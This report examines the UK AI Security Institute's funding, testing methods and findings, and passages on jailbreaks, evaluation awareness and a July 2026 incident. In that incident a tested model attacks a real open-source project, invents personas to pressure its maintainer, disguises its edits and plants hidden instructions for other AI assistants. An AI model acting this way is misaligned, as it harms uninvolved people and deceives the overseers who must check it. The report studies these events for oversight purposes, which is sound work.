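DSIT reports that AISI has grown to over 100 technical staff, and AISI gives the same number. The Star's figure of roughly 100 employees in total is probably a little low, because AISI also has policy, operations and strategy teams. Several of its senior staff previously worked for the companies it tests or their competitors. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

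Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), which is high for the British civil service but low for the AI industry. The Star reports that many of them had turned down industry packages worth millions of dollars. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by the time of the article a valuation of $900 billion seemed possible.

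A bigger budget would not solve this. If all 100 technical staff earned the maximum, their salaries would total about £14.5 million a year, less than a quarter of AISI's funding. The institute could afford to pay them rather more if government pay rules allowed it. But giving each of them $2 million a year, a modest version of what the companies offer, would cost about $200 million, two and a half times the yearly budget. AISI has to recruit people who are willing to take a large pay cut for a few years of public service, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has done very effectively. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, described the same difficulty at the House hearing and said he hoped CAISI could attract talented people for similar "tours of duty".

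A reorganisation of government may make it harder for the AI Security Institute (AISI) to keep its staff. In July 2026 ministers began moving the responsibilities of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected the change to take 12 months, which he called "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models". He asked for reassurance that AISI would not lose momentum. The four-year budget should protect AISI's money during the move, but it gives less protection against delays in hiring and approving contracts.

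### Grants to outside researchers

AISI also funds AI safety work outside the institute. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, ministers announced £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from the risks of AI (Computer Weekly, *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*). In March 2025 AISI opened a £5 million Challenge Fund. It offered up to £200,000 per project (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*), so it could fund at least 25 projects. DSIT (2025) invited researchers and non-profit organisations from anywhere in the world to apply, and gave priority to work that would not happen without the grant.

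AISI now puts its grants at more than £15 million. It does not say which schemes that total includes, so adding the two earlier sums could count the same money twice. AISI also describes "mobilising" the money, so partners may contribute some of it. Even if AISI paid the whole £15 million from its own budget in one year, three-quarters of that year's funding would remain for its own staff and tests.

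Cavanaugh and Camilleri regard the technical staff as AISI's most critical asset and advise the institute against becoming a research funder. Grants let AISI, which cannot match industry salaries, use the skills of academics who would never join the civil service. But AISI's staff have to judge the applications and follow the results, and the people best able to do so are the ones who test models.

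### What money can buy

AISI spends its money mainly on skilled people, followed by computing power and places to run tests. A red team testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make anthrax may use an algorithm to send it thousands of questions, because a model that refuses a request a hundred times may comply on the next attempt. Tests of hacking ability need even more preparation. AISI has tested models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Engineers have to build a network for the model to attack, make sure the attack can succeed, and record how far each attempt gets. They also have to keep replacing such tests, because a test that every new model passes no longer shows which models are more dangerous.

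Much of AISI's computing power comes on top of the £60 million a year. AISI has priority access to British public supercomputers and related facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Their cost should not be added to AISI's budget, because AISI does not own them and the government is expanding them for British research generally. Priority access is still valuable, since renting the same capacity might take a large part of a small agency's funds.

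AISI's access to models depends on the companies. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that a government spokesperson told the House of Lords in June 2026 that developers respect AISI very well, and that "is why it has early access". On this view, money buys access indirectly, by paying for experts whose findings the companies want. This is partly right, but respect did not prevent a 17-day interruption in the autumn, when the White House asked American companies to hold new models back from AISI.

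Accounts also differ on how much the companies show AISI once it has access. The Star reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained, while AISI claims "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches. Both may be true if the companies discuss their safety methods but keep their training data and techniques private. In either case, the companies decide what to share, and a much larger budget for AISI would not change that.

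## What the institute's tests have found

AISI's published tests are the best public evidence of whether its funding has produced real skill, and on the whole they suggest it has. AISI has measured dangerous abilities within days or weeks of a model's launch and explained its methods openly enough for outsiders to criticise them. Its red team has found weaknesses that at least one developer fixed before release. The tests are much weaker evidence that a model will behave well in ordinary use, because the newest models often identify a situation as a likely test.

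### How a test runs

AISI was testing models before release by February 2024. By December 2025, when it published AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. A full test has roughly five stages:

1. The developer gives AISI access to a model, often before the public has it. For some tests the developer supplies a version with its safeguards switched off.
2. Testers measure what the model can do. They use question sets that a computer can mark, longer tasks such as writing a laboratory plan, and practice computer networks for the model to attack. They repeat each task, often ten times, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.
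3. The red team attacks the safeguards to see how hard it is to make the model help with something its developer has forbidden.
4. Analysts read the record of what the model did. A high score can mislead if the model took a short cut, and in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.
5. AISI tells the developer what it found, informs the government and publishes some of the results.

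In the first stage, the testers measure what a model can do with its safeguards off. If a model refuses to attack a network with its safeguards on, the testers learn that they worked on that occasion, but not whether the model could carry out the attack if somebody got past them. The testers can then test the safeguards separately. The most worrying combination is a model with a dangerous ability and weak safeguards.

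A single test can involve a lot of work. For biology, AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions and set a human standard for models by giving them to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38 per cent. For longer tasks, it marks a model's laboratory plan out of ten, and a mark below five means the plan lacks something essential. It had some of the plans tried in a real laboratory to check that those with good marks worked.

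Much less is public about how findings reach ministers. Governments rarely publish the advice they receive, so outsiders cannot tell how often a test has changed a minister's mind. In the clearest public example, AISI published a striking result on cyber security in December 2026, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, then told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

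### How fast abilities have grown

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of results for models released between 2022 and October 2025. The table shows some of the main results.

| Ability | Earlier models | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks suited to an apprentice | Under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
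| Simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | Worse than experts (2022) | Up to 60% better than experts |

In the last row, the experts scored 38 per cent, so a model that does 60 per cent better than they did gets about 61 per cent of the marks.

AISI also tested whether models help non-scientists. Participants who used a frontier model to plan a virology experiment had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with participants who had only the internet. If 20 per cent of the internet-only group succeeded, for example, about 54 per cent of the model users would. Carrying out a feasible plan also takes equipment and practical skill.

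The most quoted trend is in the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months, then cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. That change raised the implied growth from about 2.8 times a year to nearly six times. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that two later models had "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend.

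These figures are good evidence that abilities rose quickly, but weaker evidence about what happens next. AISI calls this kind of measure an inexact predictor, because models fail at some tasks that take people little time and easily finish others that people find hard. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* also quotes AISI as saying that the evidence does not show how the rate of progress will change or how models would perform against defended company systems.

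The *Frontier AI Trends Report* mostly does not name the models tested, because AISI wanted to describe the field without ranking companies. The report can help a minister decide how worried to be, but it offers little help to a customer choosing between products. No developer is known to have changed a model because of it, which is unsurprising because it combines results that AISI could already have discussed privately with each developer.

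### Two tests of hacking ability

In the same publication, AISI found that frontier models still struggled with realistic attacks that required success at several stages. That finding was out of date about four months later. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI had published its own results by 14 April, when the software developer Simon Willison blogged about them.

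AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of separate puzzles in which the model had to find and use a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

The second was a cyber range, a practice network on which a model has to complete a long attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a company. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computing section and never finished.

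Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If it succeeds in 3 of them, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The average number of steps is more informative, because every attempt counts towards it whether or not the model finishes. The network was also easier to attack than most real networks that attackers would target, because it had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

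In another respect, the test may have understated the danger. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker with more money could let the model work longer.

Willison (2026) took the results as independent support for Anthropic's claims about the model. Such support is useful because a company that calls its product dangerously capable is also advertising it, so outsiders had reason to wonder how much of the claim was marketing. Soon afterwards AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete "The Last Ones". Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported the institute's view that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

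There is no public sign that Anthropic changed anything because of the April test. It had restricted access to Mythos Preview when it introduced the model, and AISI's account of the test mentions no changes. Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version that was better at hacking. According to Help Net Security, that version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

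AISI then built harder ranges, and published the results from the hardest, Zero Energy, on 1 December, after the column appeared. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. It had stronger security than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no weak path deliberately left for the model to find.

According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber test in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, but typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run by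 either model took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Twelve successes out of twelve is much firmer evidence than three out of ten, since the confidence interval now starts at about 74 per cent. However, the models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. The result shows what the models could do for somebody who had got round those safeguards or stolen a model.

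The AI security company Irregular also evaluated the model and reached a slightly more reassuring conclusion. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings can be right, because Zero Energy follows many good security practices but may still fall short of what Irregular would call fully hardened.

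OpenAI's own danger scale depends on this distinction. OpenAI gives its highest rating for hacking, "Critical", to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached this level.

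It is uncertain whether AISI's test influenced that rating. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI had already said, based on its own early tests, that it could not rule out the "Critical" level. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it with the "Critical" rating about a week later, so the company could have taken the results into account. Neither organisation is known to have said that OpenAI did.

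Zero Energy also shows how quickly such tests go out of date. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," Henry de Zoete, who leads AISI, wrote in a post quoted by Constantin. The range took five months of specialist work to build, and both new models passed the first time AISI used it on them. AISI can still use it to measure weaker models, or to compare how quickly and cheaply stronger ones finish.

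### Weaknesses in every system

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add separate programs that monitor conversations for misuse. A jailbreak is an attack that gets past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests, which makes it far more useful to a criminal than one that works only once.

By December 2025 AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

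Safeguards are still useful. AISI measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes and the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. A novice would probably need much longer, and a safeguard that takes an expert 7 hours to defeat will stop many people who would otherwise have caused harm.

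The improvement was uneven. Some recent models still gave way to simple, widely available attacks, and safeguards were much stronger against biological misuse than in most other subjects. More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attack. General ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance among models in a public competition. AISI concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much effort its developer had put into them.

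AISI compared only two models, which it did not name, so the result is weak evidence of a trend. The comparison measured whether a model would answer forbidden questions, which is only part of the risk, because the answer might be wrong or too technical for the person asking. In February 2026 AISI reported an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours an expert needs to jailbreak a model may soon stop being a good measure of safety.

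AISI's best claim to have changed a product comes from its work on model security. The Star reported that before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI fixed flaws the institute had found, and AISI has described continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI to improve the security of their models. This evidence is convincing but limited. It comes from a newspaper article and AISI's own general descriptions, and it does not show how serious the flaws were or whether OpenAI would have found them without help.

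Even a cooperative developer can only fix models it still controls, and it does not control open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. If that gap holds, fixing a closed model gives banks and hospitals several months to improve their defences, but it does not remove the danger.

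### Whether AI can out-argue experts

AISI also studies how models affect the people who talk to them. In June 2026 it published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) with the University of Oxford, and a later version added a follow-up from September. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. They registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the analysis with the most exciting result afterwards.

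In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A person or an AI model then tried to persuade them in a text conversation, and they rated the proposal again. Other participants chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so that the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway. The human persuaders had incentives to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of the trained groups. The debaters had also chosen the proposals they thought they could argue best.

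| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then tried to help the humans by letting 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI in the same round of the experiment from 6.0 points to 4.1. When the AI had to write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

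The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come mainly from quantity. It wrote about 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54, and it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed version. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

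In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI model increased the average donation by 21 pence relative to the comparison group, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the same charity increased it by about 7 pence. This is good evidence that the effect extends to behaviour, although 21 pence from an unexpected bonus is easier to give away than savings.

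Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' influence was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for about 14 minutes, and a political campaign would struggle to get that much attention from ordinary voters. The study supports the claim that AI is better than experts at persuading people in a text conversation, but it does not show that AI can easily swing an election.

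No developer is known to have changed a model because of this study. The models came from several companies, and no one company could simply fix their persuasiveness, since the ability to explain a subject quickly and in detail is much of what customers pay for. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that how accurate these systems are will depend on the people who build and deploy them. Improving accuracy might prevent some of the harm, but the AI would still be very persuasive.

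### When a model suspects that it is in a test

The tests described so far mostly measure what a model can do. Testers also want to know what it will do when it has an opportunity to misbehave, which AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls "a significantly harder scientific problem". A model that knows it is being tested may behave well, so testers may learn very little about how it behaves at other times.

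In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe AISI's tests of whether four models would try to sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the models. They also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use, because the lack of sabotage would be much weaker evidence if they could.

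Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, has become common. AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Testers learn almost nothing from a clean result if a model that would sabotage safety research can recognise most tests and behave well in them. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would sabotage research in real use, and that a good test would expose such a model four times out of five. If the model cannot recognise tests, a clean result reduces the 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If such a model recognises 96 per cent of tests and behaves well in all of those, the test would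 expose it only about 3 per cent of the time, and a clean result would leave the chance of sabotage at 9.7 per cent.

This is the worst case, because a model can suspect that it is in a test without being sure, and it can be sure and still act as it would have done anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's internal audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the audit's records, Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice the model made, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The audit used different tests from AISI's, so its 43 per cent is not directly comparable with AISI's 96 per cent, but the two figures are consistent with a model that often suspects a test and only sometimes acts on the suspicion.

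cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the model behave better or worse. This is a fair criticism. Without such an estimate, nobody can say how much to discount a good result.

Making the tests more realistic would help, but it is difficult because a capable model can use small clues that the testers did not know they had left. In April 2026 AISI put a software agent inside a sealed test environment on its own research platform. Despite precautions, the agent worked out AISI's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research history.

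Evaluation awareness weakens some other results much less. A model cannot fake the hacking skill needed to break into Zero Energy, so a genuine success is strong evidence of ability whether or not the model believes it is being tested. A failure is weaker evidence of inability, because the model might be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. By December 2025, AISI had seen models sandbag when told to, but had not found one doing it unprompted. Its detection methods worked less well on a larger model with a harder task.

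After a model attacked real people during an AISI test in July 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommended treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. That reasoning may be poor, and the model might repeat it in real use.

If tests before release cannot settle how a model will behave, someone has to keep watching it afterwards. Companies increasingly use one AI model to check the actions and written reasoning of another. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. That finding strengthens the case for the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September. They could also watch a model doing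 ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test than in a scenario built by AISI.

### Why a finding is not a certificate

AISI reports what happened in its tests under particular conditions, but does not certify that a model is safe. For example, it found that Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens and nobody defending the network. Certifying a model, as regulators do with aircraft, would mean stating that it met a required standard and that people could rely on it.

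Turning AISI's findings into certificates would require an agreed standard, and AI does not yet have a widely accepted one. The standard would need to settle how many successful attacks out of ten should stop a release, and whether that number should change if the developer has strong safeguards or if only a few trusted customers will have access. AISI can provide evidence for these decisions, but they also depend on how much risk the public should accept, and testers have no special authority to judge that.

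Models also change more easily than aircraft. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested never completed "Cooling Tower", but within weeks a newer version did, so a certificate based on the first result would already have been out of date. AISI has also found that a model can solve harder tasks when given a larger computing budget. A certifier would have to decide which version and computing budget the certificate covered, and test again whenever either changed.

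A company can truthfully say that AISI tested its model even if the results were alarming. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, supported the most serious rating on OpenAI's own scale, and OpenAI was already selling the model when the results became public.

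## A test that went wrong and a model withheld

In July 2026 a model that AISI was testing attacked a real software project, which shows that testing a dangerous model can put outsiders at risk. In September Anthropic released a new model that AISI had not been able to test first, so AISI's access to a major model can lapse without any public explanation. Both events were public before the column appeared.

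### The July incident

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. According to its *Incident Report*, it ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. Each model had to get into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had connected the test machines to the open internet so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The models worked inside a sandbox, which isolated them from AISI's other systems.

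Between 25 and 28 July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used the internet connection to attack people who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, because the attacker tampers with software that the real target may use. The model invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent real people messages, some containing harmful code, and left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants.

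The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it in a secure environment built for that purpose. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and had depended on people being alert.

AISI's security team discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general monitoring picked up data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the record of the run within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped the tests and isolated the machines. By then the activity had been going on for about three days. Before publishing its account on 4 August, AISI told GitHub, the website that hosts the project, and the two worked together to remove what the model had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

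AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The 21 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves, even in hacking tests. The runs affected one another, since one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. In some runs AISI had also set up the task wrongly, so that to the model the task appeared solvable only by going outside the exercise. The mistake does not explain every case, because the model sometimes behaved the same way when it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

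AISI accepted part of the blame. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and it had no live monitoring designed for such a test.

Anthropic's first response was cautious. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to test increasingly capable agents safely. Anthropic was in no position to be harsh, because it had reported three incidents of its own on 30 July. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The main difference was that an outside evaluator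 had connected the models to the internet by mistake in those tests, whereas AISI had done so on purpose in its own.

### What the investigations concluded

AISI and Anthropic investigated the incident separately but shared their findings, and both published on 23 October. AISI mainly wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake. During the attack the model had referred to its victims as "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. Believing this might have been reasonable in a practice network where much else was simulated.

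Järviniemi and colleagues, who carried out AISI's investigation, tested this by replaying the incident. When a model works on a long task, software periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary, to keep it within the amount of text the model can handle. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, using a simulator to supply the responses so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

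With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still went on attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Evidence that the victim was real did not change what the model did, but a plain prohibition stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. This suggests that AISI might have prevented much of the behaviour in July by stating what was off limits, although an instruction at the start of a task could work better or worse than one in a summary. The result is less encouraging for companies that give models long tasks without supervision, because nobody can list in advance everything a model should not do.

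Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would be expected to have one. It sometimes took the year 2026 as a sign that its environment was fake, though Anthropic had released it in June 2026. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion allows them to finish a task, but they could not confirm this without knowing how Anthropic had trained the model.

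Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent. The other six did so in 8 per cent or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs it wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

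Anthropic's newer models did much better. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code about once in 300 runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. AISI therefore would not say with confidence that the models had improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed on whether the change came from better training or from awareness of the test.

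They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, and Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarises its conduct as "severe overreach and dishonesty". Anthropic's agreement is significant because the company had an obvious interest in blaming the test conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) does note that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the usual safeguards were off.

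An earlier Anthropic study examined the company's own incidents. In one, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's flawed written reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A tester who relies on that reasoning could be misled in the same way.

### What AISI changed, and who oversees it

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its testing, after work supported by the National Cyber Security Centre. It had made three main changes:

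- Testers now have to justify internet access for each test, and finer controls limit what a model can reach.
- New monitoring watches a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Test designers assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and they check that the model can solve the task in the intended way.

AISI also scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for incidents it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It used what it had learned to design the 100 simulated scenarios, and on 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than OpenAI's previous models. OpenAI had given AISI the model voluntarily, so AISI published this embarrassing result even though it needed the company's goodwill.

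AISI itself identified the faults that these changes address, and it decided when it had corrected them well enough to start again. In August, Fortune published an argument that AISI needed more scrutiny, and the published facts give it considerable support. AISI had decided for itself how to run models it knew were skilled at hacking, and its decision exposed people who had never agreed to take part in an experiment. No outside body is known to have approved the arrangements beforehand. Ministers are responsible for AISI because it is part of DSIT, but a minister is unlikely to notice that a test machine has more internet access than it needs.

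AISI is not known to have replied to Fortune directly, but its account of the incident contains a partial answer. It describes AISI as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" that found the problem through its own procedures and disclosed it publicly. AISI deserves credit for the disclosure. Its claim about its procedures is weaker, because the alarm went off only when the model used Tor, and less conspicuous activity might have continued for longer.

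An outside review is the better answer. In August, AISI said it intended to have METR, which Amodei later named as a suitable evaluator, examine the incident independently, though the two were still working out the scope. By late October, AISI was sharing the records with METR. Anthropic had made a similar arrangement for its own incidents and published some of the terms. METR would have an initial eight weeks, access to records from outside the incident period, and permission to hear confidential information from staff. Comparable terms at AISI would let METR judge whether the July incident was an isolated mistake or part of a pattern.

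Even a thorough review by METR would cover only one incident, and at AISI's invitation. The AI companies were in much the same position, since they too chose their evaluators and decided what to show them. An outside panel that had to approve the riskiest tests would be a stronger check, but its approvals would take time. AISI often has only a few weeks with a model before launch, so a slow panel might leave some models untested. Any outside reviewer would also need its own technical staff, and most of the people who best understand such tests work for AISI, METR or the companies.

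### The release of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The model had relaxed safeguards, and only approved partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, could use it. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not tested it before release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) covered the news on 9 September.

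According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the FT called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access. Around the same time, Anthropic gave the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the older Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1, so it was still willing to work with public bodies outside the United States.

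Reports differ on whether Anthropic turned AISI down or never offered the model. Most say that it "declined" to submit Mythos 5.1, which suggests that someone had asked for it. Anthropic has not explained, and it did not answer ITPro's questions before the publication of *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. No minister is known to have commented publicly. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release the week before. The statement did not deny the report. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, cites the Financial Times's sources as saying that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI.

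The limited release made the missing test less serious, because Anthropic knew who its partners were and could presumably withdraw the model if something went wrong. But AISI still had good reason to examine Mythos 5.1, because the model's relaxed safeguards would let those partners use more of its hacking ability than ordinary customers can.

### Whether the US government played a part

British officials suspected that Washington had influenced the decision. The Financial Times reported their fear of a "wider protectionist shift" among American AI companies, and TNW adds that they saw Anthropic as falling into line with the Trump administration. Their suspicion is weak evidence on its own, because the officials did not take part in the decision and may have been guessing at the reasons.

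Stronger evidence emerged two weeks later. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Politico report of 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

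If that is literally true, the policy also covered Mythos 5.1, which had come out three weeks earlier. Anthropic had a strong reason to comply because, according to ITPro, it had offered the US government expanded early access to its models to end the export-control dispute in June.

The difficulty is that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, at about the time Mythos 5.1 came out. The policy might still have applied to GPT-6 Astra. In late September, Washington asked the companies to let American testers go first, and those testers may have finished with GPT-6 Astra early enough for AISI to have its turn. The official may also have exaggerated how long the policy had existed, or how consistently the White House had applied it. Anthropic may have had its own reasons, such as a tight schedule or a belief that Mythos 5.1 was too similar to Mythos 5 to need another test.

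American involvement in the late September case is therefore fairly well supported, although the evidence comes from anonymous sources in one newspaper. American involvement is also plausible for Mythos 5.1, and the official's remark makes it more plausible, but nobody has published direct evidence of a request about that model.

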